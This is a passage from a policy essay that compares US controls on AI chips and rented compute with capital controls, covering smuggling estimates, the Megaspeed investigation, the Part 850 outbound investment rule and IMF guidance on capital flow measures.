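Governments also tend to tighten controls when a lot of money is already flowing in, so simple before-and-after comparisons are misleading. To correct for this, Forbes, Fratzscher and Straub (2015), in *Capital Flow Management Measures*, estimated how likely each country was to change its rules, given its circumstances, and compared countries that did so with similar countries that didn't. Their data, described in an earlier version called *Capital Controls and Macroprudential Measures*, covered weekly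 changes in 60 countries from 2009 to 2011. Most measures had no significant effect on capital flows, exchange rates or share prices. Rules meant to make the financial system safer did reduce some signs of fragility, so a measure can lower risk without reducing the flow.

### Why yes-or-no measures gave unclear answers

Many earlier studies took their data from an IMF yearbook that records whether a country has a given type of restriction. Brazil's tax on foreign bond purchases would be a "yes" at both 2 percent and 6 percent. A researcher using these data would see no change in policy in the month when the tax tripled, and so could not link any fall in inflows to the increase. In *Learning to Regulate*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that such data also count every restriction as equally severe.

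Two IMF working papers from early 2026 offer finer measures. *Beyond Binary* (Li 2026) scores the openness of 193 countries between 0 and 1 from 1996 to 2022, and updates the scores daily as rules change. Baba and colleagues built two quarterly indexes, one of how restrictive each country's rules are and one of how those rules change. Both papers measure the rules that governments report to the IMF, so a strict rule that everyone evades will still look strict.

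Sun and colleagues used a language model to extract 5,198 measures and their dates from the yearbook. They then looked at investment funds in China, Australia and the United States, and found that restrictions on inflows significantly reduced the money coming in within a month. Three countries are a small sample, and the result doesn't show whether the money came in later or by another route.

People usually get around capital controls in one of three ways. They relabel a transaction, for example by recording a three-month loan as an advance payment for exports. They use an exempt category, as investors in Brazil did with derivatives until the government taxed those too. Or they trade offshore, as speculators against the Malaysian ringgit did. Chip buyers have similarly named a false final user on export papers, bought chips just below the legal limits, and rented computers in another country.

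### Chips that reached China illegally

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimated that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought restricted chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China, about 3 percent of the world's AI compute. That figure is the median, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (Computing power is measured by speed on 8-bit numbers, and one B200 counts as more than two H100s.) Smuggling seems to have grown quickly, from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

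Epoch AI combined two methods. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say have gone missing from legal supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. The researchers then adjusted for possible false allegations and for undetected smuggling. They guessed that about a quarter of the smuggling had come to light, partly because investigators detect roughly that share of tax evasion, but they allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

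The estimate of how many chips were smuggled depends most on the guess about detection. Suppose half of the alleged chips, 141,000, really reached China. If those were a quarter of all the chips smuggled in, the total was 564,000. At a detection rate of 80 percent the total falls to 176,000, and at 10 percent it rises to 1.4 million.

The second method starts with sellers inside China. Reporters had found dozens of dealers offering banned chips, and the researchers multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each, then added an estimate for companies that arrange their own smuggling. The median was 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The two results support each other to some extent, but both depend on what journalists and prosecutors happened to find.

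Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90 percent of the alleged total. In the larger one, US prosecutors accused several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly place only $510 million worth in China, although they seem to believe that more than half of the servers got there.

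Trade statistics provide a separate check. A September 2026 analysis reported on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case. The comparison is possible because buying restricted chips is legal in China, so importers there have less reason to hide them from customs than exporters in Malaysia do. Countries' trade figures often differ for legitimate reasons too, but those reasons seldom produce a sixfold gap.

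Older estimates are lower, partly because they covered less time. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from under 20,000 to nearly 800,000. CNAS judged in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 2025) that smuggling "significantly undermines" the controls. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS's estimate for 2024, so their similar results don't independently confirm each other.

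### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia visited its sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Nobody has publicly explained the other 50,000. They could be in China, but they could also have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them went to China.

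The US Commerce Department started investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), a Reuters report. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That month American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The US Justice Department has since led a criminal investigation.

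Singapore police found too little evidence that Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for playing down her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. It also says it cooperated with the inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, as CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports.

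In late November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List. By default, it will refuse licences to supply them. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the listing cites a significant risk of diversion but doesn't say that any occurred.

Nvidia refused to sell to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing. A manufacturer can stop supplying a suspicious customer within a day, while a government has to build a case first. But Megaspeed had already received tens of thousands of chips by then, and neither the refusal nor the listing recovers them.

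### Renting abroad, and China's share of the total

Chinese companies probably get more compute by renting it abroad than by smuggling chips. Renting abroad was generally legal before the November rule. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s (about 34,000 H100-equivalents) through a Japanese cloud company. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 chips of the same generation in Indonesia. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in Southeast Asia, where many customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

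ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, written in 2026, added up every source it could find. For rented chips, it assigned a range to each known data centre with Chinese customers and added an allowance for those nobody had discovered. The figures are in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Median estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
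| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is about 14 percent of the 20 million that leading chip companies had sold worldwide. A companion article by ChinaTalk estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at 2.8 million. Its author admitted to a lot of guesswork, so the match should be given less weight.

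Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, not counting chips rented abroad. Including ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips lowers the smuggled share to just over a fifth.

The amount rented is the least certain number in the table. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, which would be anywhere from a small part of the world's supply to nearly half of it. Cloud companies could narrow this range from their billing records. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

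China's share has probably changed since spring, but it isn't certain whether it rose or fell. Epoch AI reported in October that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google. That is more than two-thirds of ChinaTalk's figure for China's total. But Chinese buyers may soon receive the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which would add a fifth to China's total if there really are 600,000 of them.

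### Which leak is easier to stop?

Chips are physical objects that very few companies make, and a large order attracts attention. Epoch AI describes a Chinese dealer's $120 million order that was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia. Epoch AI also estimates that smuggled chips resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and Nvidia won't repair them if they fail. For a developer with a fixed budget, doubling the price has the same effect as a 100 percent tax.

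Rented compute crosses the border without any shipment. Malaysian customs officers see servers arrive from Taiwan, but the servers stay in Malaysia when customers abroad rent them. Balance-of-payments data are little help in measuring these rentals because they combine payments for rented chips with those for ordinary software and storage.

For decades, banks have had to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transfers, and supervisors check that they do. Cloud companies have no comparable system. The Biden administration proposed in January 2024 to require them to identify foreign customers, but ChinaTalk was still calling for such a rule more than two years later. Tan notes that providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, although they could.

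Klein's point about gates applies to the US control on renting chips, which is new and will probably leak more in its first years than the older controls on sales do now. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022 and has gradually built up a system of licences, inspections and blacklists. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 BIS was still mapping how Chinese firms rent chips abroad.

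Once officials find a rental, though, they can end it far more easily than they can recover a smuggled chip. Suppliers can also pressure cloud companies before officials act. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia set a 51 percent non-Chinese quota for overseas cloud partners in early November, before the rule took effect. If the quota applies to chips, a partner with 10,000 could still rent 4,900 to Chinese firms. By 26 November, some sellers were refusing to supply cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese firms, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*.

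Some Chinese companies anticipated the rule and had contacted data-centre operators about reserving capacity, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story based on three unnamed people. A long contract protects a customer less than a stock of chips would, because the data centre may now need a licence to continue the service.

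### Do the controls slow Chinese developers?

Chip controls could reduce the compute Chinese developers obtain, slow the improvement of their models, or make the world safer. The evidence is best for the first. Nvidia said in November 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had been contributing 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. ChinaTalk later estimated China's share of world compute at 14 percent, with about half of that coming through smuggling or foreign rentals. The two percentages measure different things, and American companies would have bought far more chips after 2023 even without the controls. But high black-market prices suggest that Chinese buyers want many more chips than they can get.

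It is harder to establish whether this slows the development of their models. Economists can compare a country that imposed capital controls with a similar one that didn't, but no country without chip controls is similar enough to China for such a comparison. People therefore argue from a few well-known cases.

Some argue that scarcity makes developers more efficient. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in late 2024 with about 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800s, which have slower connections between chips than the H100. Meta had used about 31 million H100-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model, and V3 beat it on most published tests. Much of the saving came from V3's design, which uses only about 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights for each token and so needs far less arithmetic.

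In the same case, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processor cores on each chip to manage data traffic, which they said limited the chip's computing speed. A chip with faster links would probably have needed fewer cores for this. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money.

Efficiency gains also do little to close a gap if competitors can copy them. DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers can use them too. If a method cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of ten, an American developer with ten times as many chips gets the same saving and still has ten times as much effective compute.

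A shortage of compute translates very roughly into a delay. If training becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, a developer with half as much compute reaches a given result about nine months later than it otherwise would, and one with a tenth as much reaches it about two and a half years later. These estimates are too high for a developer that can learn from other companies' published work or distil their models. They may be too low for one that needs a lot of compute for experiments to find better training methods.

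The controls may have slowed Chinese developers even if one of them produces a strong model. Stanciuc links the American review of foreign chip rentals to the Chinese model Kimi K3, which drew attention to this gap in the rules. If a developer had access to advanced chips abroad, its success is weak evidence of what it could have done without them.

The other common argument is that controls push China to make its own chips. Chinese-made chips were already nearly a third of ChinaTalk's total, and about three-quarters of those came from Huawei. But China's government wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, so the controls can't be the only cause of this growth. They have made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips, because a company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips has much less reason to avoid Huawei's.

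Home-made chips so far replace only part of what Chinese developers can't buy. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, about 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million produced by the United States. (The B300 is a later and faster chip than the B200.) ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese chips always deliver their advertised performance. If they don't, its figure for home-made compute is too high. Separate US controls on chipmaking equipment make it harder for Chinese factories to catch up, but the push towards home-made chips could still weaken the chip controls over many years.

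Overall, the evidence suggests that the controls cause a delay rather than a halt or no effect. The length of the delay is unknown, but before November 2026 renting computing power probably kept it much shorter than the limits on chip sales alone would suggest.

### Does a delay make anyone safer?

Supporters of the controls worry mainly about military and intelligence uses. A large American lead in compute may help with those, but even a fairly small amount of compute can be useful. Tan considers INF Tech's 2,300 chips enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. A control that prevents the largest training runs may therefore do little to stop a military laboratory from adapting a model that somebody else has published.

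Some effects of the controls could increase risk. If scarcity leads developers to publish cheaper training methods, more people everywhere can train capable models. Tan also notes that American intelligence agencies may learn about Chinese AI from customers of American cloud companies, and would lose that information if those customers left. China can also retaliate. After BIS published the affiliates rule in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths. China also makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need.

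Chile's deposit suggests another way to judge the chip controls, because it mattered less for how much money came in than for how suddenly the money could leave. The chip controls also changed how companies got computing power. Those that couldn't buy advanced chips rented them in countries where the United States had influence over the supplier. Washington could cut off those rentals later, unlike chips already in China. Tan warned in May that Washington could do this only once, and that doing it too early would use up the option for a small gain. BIS has now started to cut off access. Chinese developers that lose their rentals will have a stronger reason to depend on chips the United States can't reach.

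For people who worry that any developer might build a dangerous system, a delay in China is useful only if someone uses the time, for example to test models more carefully. The chip controls don't require anyone to do that, and American developers can still buy as many chips as they can afford for use in the United States.

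## Would it be easier to control the developer's money?

A government might prefer to limit how much money a developer can raise instead of restricting its chips. A bank can hold a payment of $1 billion, but customs officers can't stop an engineer in Beijing from logging in to a computer in Johor. Limiting funding works only if the money crosses a border the government controls and the developer can't get compute without it.

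### Where a leading developer gets its money

OpenAI's annualised revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) passed $20 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic's reached $14 billion in February 2026, up from about $1 billion at the start of 2025. Both companies spent more on training and running models than customers paid them, so they kept selling shares. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. Later that month OpenAI announced the first $110 billion of a new round: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank. Much of Amazon's money depended on conditions that OpenAI had not yet met.

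Amazon rents out chips and Nvidia makes them, so 73 percent of that money was to come from companies that sell compute. OpenAI also agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years. Anthropic had made a similar deal with Microsoft and Nvidia in November 2025. Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft computing that runs on Nvidia's chips.

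These investments cost a chip maker less than they seem to. If a chip maker buys $10 billion of a developer's shares and the developer spends all the money on the chip maker's chips, it has in effect exchanged chips for shares. At Nvidia's gross margin of 71 percent, those chips cost $2.9 billion to make.

Developers and their suppliers also borrow. The cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 against its Nvidia chips, which the lenders could take if it didn't repay them. In late 2025 Elon Musk's xAI reportedly arranged for a separate company to raise about $20 billion, buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI. Woodward and Rogoyski think most leading developers have a level of debt, relative to their income, that few other industries would tolerate.

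For an American developer, most of this money never crosses a border. If the United States had barred foreign investors from OpenAI's round, the company would have lost SoftBank's $30 billion, a little over a quarter of the total. To limit the rest, a government would need a domestic rule, such as a cap on bank loans secured by chips.

### A rule on money that counts FLOP

The closest real counterpart to a capital control on AI developers is an American rule known as Part 850, in force since 2 January 2025. It restricts American investment in certain Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that work on AI, chips or quantum technology. It doesn't restrict investment in American developers. For AI, the rule depends partly on how much computing the Chinese company used to train its model:

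| Operations used in training | American investment | Approximate cost of that computing |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ | Banned | Over $21 million |
| More than 10²⁴, mostly on biological sequences such as DNA | Banned | Over $2.1 million |
| More than 10²³, but below the limits above | Allowed, but the investor must notify the Treasury | Over $210,000 |
| 10²³ or less | Not restricted on this ground | Up to $210,000 |

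The costs assume H100s rented for $3 an hour and running at 40 percent of their top speed.

The rule also depends on the model's purpose. It bans investment in a company that develops AI for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, regardless of how much computing power is used. Investment in models meant for cybersecurity or for controlling robots requires a notification. If the Chinese company is on the Entity List, a deal that would otherwise need only a notification is banned.

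Part 850 doesn't match any of the four financial tools very well. It doesn't cap how much permitted investors can put in, and it doesn't require approval. The US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that officials don't review deals case by case. Investors decide for themselves whether a deal is banned. If they get it wrong, the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the deal or about $370,000, whichever is larger, and officials can also force them to sell.

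The rule applies to anyone in the United States, as well as to American citizens, permanent residents and companies. An Indian engineer in Seattle on a temporary visa counts as an American investor under it, although the June order against Anthropic's models treated such an engineer as foreign. An American executive at a foreign fund also may not take part in a decision to make an investment that the rule bans for Americans.

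### Why FLOP was a poor test for investors

An investor can look up a share price, but only the developer knows how many operations it used in training. Under the rule, investors are expected to make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", which in practice means asking the developer, having its answer written into the contract and checking public information.

The training total can also depend on another developer's model. According to the Treasury's answers, an investor must add up the operations used to train every model that went into the system, including the model that a distilled model learned from. Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou uses 10²² operations to train a small model on the answers of an American model that took 5 × 10²⁵. The start-up's own training is far below the notification threshold, but the total is five times the threshold for a ban. The investor may be unable to find this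 out, because leading American developers rarely publish their training figures.

For a model trained without distillation, the threshold can miss a strong developer. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold for a ban. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which V3 mostly outperformed, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵. If a Chinese company had trained the Llama model, Americans could not have invested in it. On training compute alone, they could have invested in the developer of the better model after filling in a form. (DeepSeek's money came from a Chinese hedge fund, so the question didn't arise.)

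Another weakness is that the rule applies only to what the company is doing when the investment is made, or what the investor has reason to expect. A fund could invest $50 million in a company whose largest model took 5 × 10²² operations, and the company could later spend the money on two runs of 10²⁵. The fund would have broken the rule only if it knew, or should have known, that such runs were likely. It doesn't have to monitor the company afterwards.

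### More than the cash

The rule's exceptions look strange if its purpose is to keep dollars away from Chinese developers. Americans may buy shares already trading on a stock exchange, in China or elsewhere, and invest through ordinary index funds. Two Chinese AI developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, each raised more than half a billion dollars by listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Americans who later buy those shares pay the previous owners, not the company, but strong demand makes it easier for the company to sell more shares at a good price.

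In the text of the rule, the US Treasury Department says it is mainly concerned about the help that comes with an investor's money. A well-known American investor can lend a start-up its reputation, help manage it and introduce it to other investors. Someone who owns a few shares through an index fund doesn't do this. The Treasury refused in 2024 to exempt small investments because even a small sum from the right person can help a young company attract more money. One commenter had proposed exempting stakes of up to $10 million and 5 percent of the company.

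Brazil taxed foreign money because it was concerned about the amount, whereas a rule designed to withhold advice and contacts may achieve its aim without making the developer any poorer. Chinese developers also have other investors. A fund belonging to the Saudi oil company Aramco invested in Zhipu in 2024, and in January 2025 China set up a state fund for AI with about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion).

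The US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports roughly 100 notifications in the rule's first 21 months. These notifications were for permitted investments, so their number doesn't show how much money the ban held back.

### What Congress changed, and what the Treasury now proposes

Part 850 rested on an executive order by President Biden, which a later president could have revoked. In December 2025 Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which, according to the law firm Steptoe, was largely meant to give the programme its own legal basis. The law also added supercomputing and hypersonic weapons to the technologies covered, and extended the programme beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and, for as long as Nicolás Maduro's government lasted, Venezuela (Orrick, *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury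 Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments*, 2025).

The law had no immediate effect on investors, because the Treasury first had to write new regulations. It proposed them on 22 October 2026. *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), from Wiley, notes that the changes would not apply to past investments and that Part 850 stays in force in the meantime. Venezuela is no longer on the list. Public comments are due by 7 December, and the law requires final regulations by 13 March 2027.

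For AI, the proposal replaces the FLOP thresholds with a ban on investing in any company from the listed countries that develops an AI system. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) calls this significantly more restrictive than the current rule, which often requires only a notification. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the proposal drops the thresholds because the technology is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models.

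A ban on the whole category is much easier to apply, because the investor no longer has to find out how the company trained its model. It also covers far more companies. Rhodium Group reads the new definition as including anything that runs on a model, such as software agents, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones. Americans could be barred from investing in a company that makes delivery drones in Shenzhen, even though it will never train a large model.

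Some smaller changes go the other way. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the new rule would ignore investments of $50,000 or less and would still exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. It also quotes Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, who argues that capital can speed up militarily useful technology as surely as a transfer of the technology itself. His argument is plausible for a start-up with few other investors, but less so for a developer that can already raise all the money it needs in China.

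Rhodium Group expects the US government to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules. Otherwise, European and Asian investors could replace American ones, much as some of the money that Brazil's tax deterred went to other countries.

### Limits on money coming in

China restricts foreign investment in its own AI developers. It caps foreign ownership of many internet services at 50 percent. Companies have long avoided the cap by raising money through a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which controls the Chinese business through contracts instead of owning it. Officials have mostly tolerated this, but they can intervene when they dislike a deal.

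Both American and Chinese officials have scrutinized Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent. It was founded in China, took money from the American firm Benchmark Capital and moved to Singapore. Rhodium Group says that the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing Benchmark's investment after the move, and that the new proposal is probably meant to prevent a repeat. The proposal would count a company as Chinese if its main business is in China, wherever its head office is, or if a Chinese person can direct its management. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, and in January 2026 China's commerce ministry began examining whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad.

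The United States screens incoming investment through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments that can ask the president to block a deal. In January 2026 President Trump ordered HieFo, a company controlled by a Chinese citizen, to give up a chip business it had bought from the American company Emcore for about $3 million. The sum was trivial, and the order was meant to protect the technology.

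Unlike Part 850, this screening can limit American developers' access to money, but only when the investor is foreign and officials see a security risk. It usually doesn't affect a foreign fund that takes a small stake without a board seat or access to technical information. A developer that loses one foreign investor can look for another, so the screening changes who owns part of the company more than how much the company can spend.

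### Compute in place of money

A developer spends much of its money on compute soon after receiving it. An investor can also supply the compute directly. Microsoft's 2023 investment in OpenAI reportedly came largely as credits for Microsoft's cloud service.

Paying in credits wouldn't by itself get an American investor around Part 850. The rule covers acquiring shares in a Chinese developer, whatever the investor gives for them. It also covers debt that can be converted into shares, and loans that carry a share of the profits or a seat on the board. But it generally doesn't cover an ordinary loan. Even a loan secured on the developer's shares isn't covered until the lender takes possession of them.

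Suppose a Chinese developer has $100 million of its own for salaries and needs another $240 million for compute. An American cloud company wants to buy $240 million of its shares, but the rule forbids it. The cloud company instead puts $240 million of prepaid compute in the developer's account, and the developer promises to pay $320 million in three years, equivalent to about 10 percent interest a year.

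| | $240 million for shares | $240 million in prepaid compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours at $3 each | 80 million | 80 million |
| What the investor gets | Part of the company | $320 million after three years |
| What the developer can buy | Anything | Time on this provider's chips |
| Can the provider stop it later? | No | Yes |
| Does Part 850 ban it? | Yes, if the developer is above the limits | No, unless the purpose is to evade the rule |

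In both cases the developer can use about 9,100 H100s for a year, enough for 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and still has its own $100 million for salaries. The prepaid compute is riskier for the developer, because it owes the $320 million even if its model fails. The cloud company may spend less than $320 million to provide the compute. If running a spare chip costs it $1.80 an hour, the 80 million hours cost it $144 million.

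Whether the deal in the last row of the table is legal depends on motive. In its answers, the Treasury says that contracts outside the rule's definition are not covered unless the parties use them "to evade or avoid" the rule. The two companies in this example wanted a share sale and chose the loan because of the ban, so officials would have a case against them. A cloud company that had never discussed a share sale could lawfully sign the same contract. Covington (2025) found the new law's definition of a covered transaction essentially identical to the old one, so Congress doesn't seem to have closed this gap.

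Export rules close part of this gap. The chips in the example total about 144 million TPP, twelve times the limit in the November rule on rented compute. The company supplying them would need a licence from BIS if they were in Malaysia, but neither rule would clearly prevent the arrangement if they were in Virginia.

Money is a worse substitute for legal access to chips than access is for money. A developer with plenty of money but no legal access has to pay smugglers' prices, so its dollars buy perhaps half as much computing. Limiting money is therefore a weak way to limit compute unless the government also controls the suppliers, in which case it has less need to limit money. Money controls would do more to slow a start-up that has to pay its bills in cash because no cloud company will give it credit.

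### Capital or a current payment?

International rules treat investment in a developer differently from the developer's spending on cloud computing. If an American fund buys shares in a developer in São Paulo, Brazil's statisticians record the purchase in the financial account, which covers investment and lending. If the developer rents chips in Virginia, they record the rent in the current account as an import of services. The IMF's Balance of Payments Manual classifies cloud computing as a computer service.

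Statisticians may record the same chips in a different part of the accounts if the contract changes. If the Brazilian developer leases foreign-owned chips for most of their working lives and takes on the risks of owning them, statisticians treat the lease as a purchase financed by a loan. They record the loan in the financial account and the chips as imported goods, though the developer may use them just as it would have used rented ones.

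The distinction also matters legally. Article VI of the IMF's founding treaty lets members control movements of capital, and the IMF has interpreted this to mean that it generally can't require a country to remove capital controls as a condition of a loan. Under Article VIII, however, members need the IMF's approval to restrict payments for current transactions. Brazil could therefore ban foreigners from buying the developer's shares, but it would need approval to refuse the developer dollars for its monthly cloud bill. A special tax on buying those dollars could also count as a restriction.

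Long-term credit is harder to classify. The treaty counts payments for services and normal short-term credit as current, so a bill due in 60 days is clearly current. Three years' credit, as in the prepaid compute example, is much more like a loan. A government could argue that the credit is a movement of capital, and the developer could reply that it is only paying late for a service.

Article VIII leaves governments two ways to limit the developer's spending on cloud computing. It protects payment for a purchase but not the purchase itself, so Brazil could forbid the developer to rent the chips, and any objection would come under trade law. Governments can also restrict payments for security reasons. Under a 1952 decision, a member that notifies the IMF of such a restriction may assume the IMF has no objection unless it hears otherwise within 30 days.

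The American export rules don't raise this problem, because they stop the supply of chips or services without restricting payment. A Chinese developer can still send dollars to a data centre in Malaysia, but the data centre can no longer get a licence to serve it.

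## When should access be tightened or restored, and who should judge?

The IMF advises its members on when to limit capital flows and when to lift those limits. Governments don't have to follow the advice, but it gives them and their critics a common standard. Compute controls have no such standard, and the IMF's standard may not suit them.

### What the IMF asks of a capital measure

The IMF presumes that foreign money is good for a country, so governments need a reason to limit it. For money coming in, the usual reason is a surge, meaning inflows well above the country's historical average. Under one of several tests, a surge occurs when the increase in inflows over a year is more than one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure normally varies) above its five-year average, and at least two standard deviations above it in at least one quarter.

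A surge of foreign money doesn't justify controls by itself, because the government can often let the currency rise, cut interest rates or buy foreign currency for its reserves. The IMF accepts controls if the currency is already overvalued, the economy is overheating and reserves are more than adequate, since none of these responses would then be sensible. It also accepts them if the surge threatens the financial system, or if a slower remedy needs time to take effect, but controls should not replace that remedy. For example, if a government's heavy borrowing keeps interest rates high and so attracts foreign money, the government should borrow less, whether or not it also taxes the inflow.

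The IMF is stricter about controls on money leaving a country, which it accepts only in a crisis or when one is imminent. These controls need to be broad, because blocking one way out can cause a rush to use the others, and they should take effect soon after they are announced.

Controls on capital inflows should end when the surge of foreign money fades. Controls on outflows should end when the exchange rate, public debt and banks are stable, the country can borrow again and its reserves are above critical levels. The IMF wants governments to plan the removal of controls when they impose them, or soon after, and to tie it to conditions like these rather than a date. Lifting controls too early can start a new outflow and force the government to reimpose them.

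### Acting before a surge

Until 2022 the IMF's advice did not support controls on inflows outside a surge. But companies can build up dangerous dollar debts slowly, and by the time lenders leave it is too late to prevent the borrowing. The IMF's *Review of the Institutional View* (2022) therefore accepted some controls without a surge, mainly on debt in foreign currency. The risk to the financial system must be high, ordinary bank rules must be insufficient, and the control must not help the country keep its currency unfairly cheap. IMF staff then check periodically whether the control is still needed.

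Some of the IMF's directors, who represent its member countries, worried that these conditions could still make governments act too late, and a few wanted the conditions to be forward-looking enough to allow a timely response. The review left out controls with social or political aims, and controls on outflows when no crisis is near. The IMF said it didn't yet have enough research to change its advice on either. It defended the strict conditions on early measures by pointing out that governments could use controls to avoid necessary reforms or gain an unfair trade advantage.

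Other directors worried about uneven treatment, since much depends on the judgement of IMF staff. A team from several departments checks that staff apply the advice consistently, but it cannot remove the difference that the security exception creates.

### The security exception

Measures adopted for security reasons still count as capital flow measures, and IMF staff describe their economic effects if they are large enough. But if a government says it adopted a measure solely for national or international security, the IMF doesn't challenge that claim, and staff don't judge whether the measure is appropriate or advise removing it.

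Two countries could therefore screen foreign investors in the same way, but if one cites national security and the other public order, the IMF assesses only the second country's screening. The IMF considers this evenhanded because every member can cite national security. That is fair between governments, but it rewards those that describe their measures in the right words. Many IMF directors warned against misuse of the national security exception.

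The United States justifies its limits on what Chinese developers can buy or rent mostly on national security grounds. A reviewer who followed the IMF's practice would list the November 2026 rule on rented compute and estimate its cost to data centres in Malaysia, but would leave the US government to decide whether the rule was too broad or should end. The IMF's conditions therefore can't simply be transferred to compute, because the IMF wouldn't apply them to rules of this kind.

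They are still useful as a standard for two reasons. First, some compute rules serve aims besides security. The January 2026 rule on chips for China makes exporters put American customers first, and the accompanying tariff raises money. A government would find it awkward to declare that security was the only reason for such a package, even though the IMF wouldn't dispute the claim.

Second, the IMF stays out of security debates because it considers itself the wrong place for them. A body with expertise in AI would have less reason to stay out. In 1951 an IMF paper proposed asking whether a security measure was genuine, whether it went too far, and whether it did unnecessary damage to other members. The IMF left that test out of its formal decision a year later. Outsiders could apply at least part of the test to the November rule without seeing secret intelligence. For example, they could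 judge whether exempting Brazilian universities would weaken the rule.

### What would count as a surge?

The most literal equivalent of a surge in capital inflows would be a surge in an AI developer's compute, but compute grows too fast for the IMF's test. Suppose a developer starts with one unit of compute and quadruples its total every year. It adds 3 units in the first year, then 12, 48, 192 and 768. In the sixth year it adds 3,072, which is 15 times the average of the previous five. By that measure the developer is always in a surge. Officials who looked at the growth rate instead would never find one, because the rate stays at 300 percent a year.

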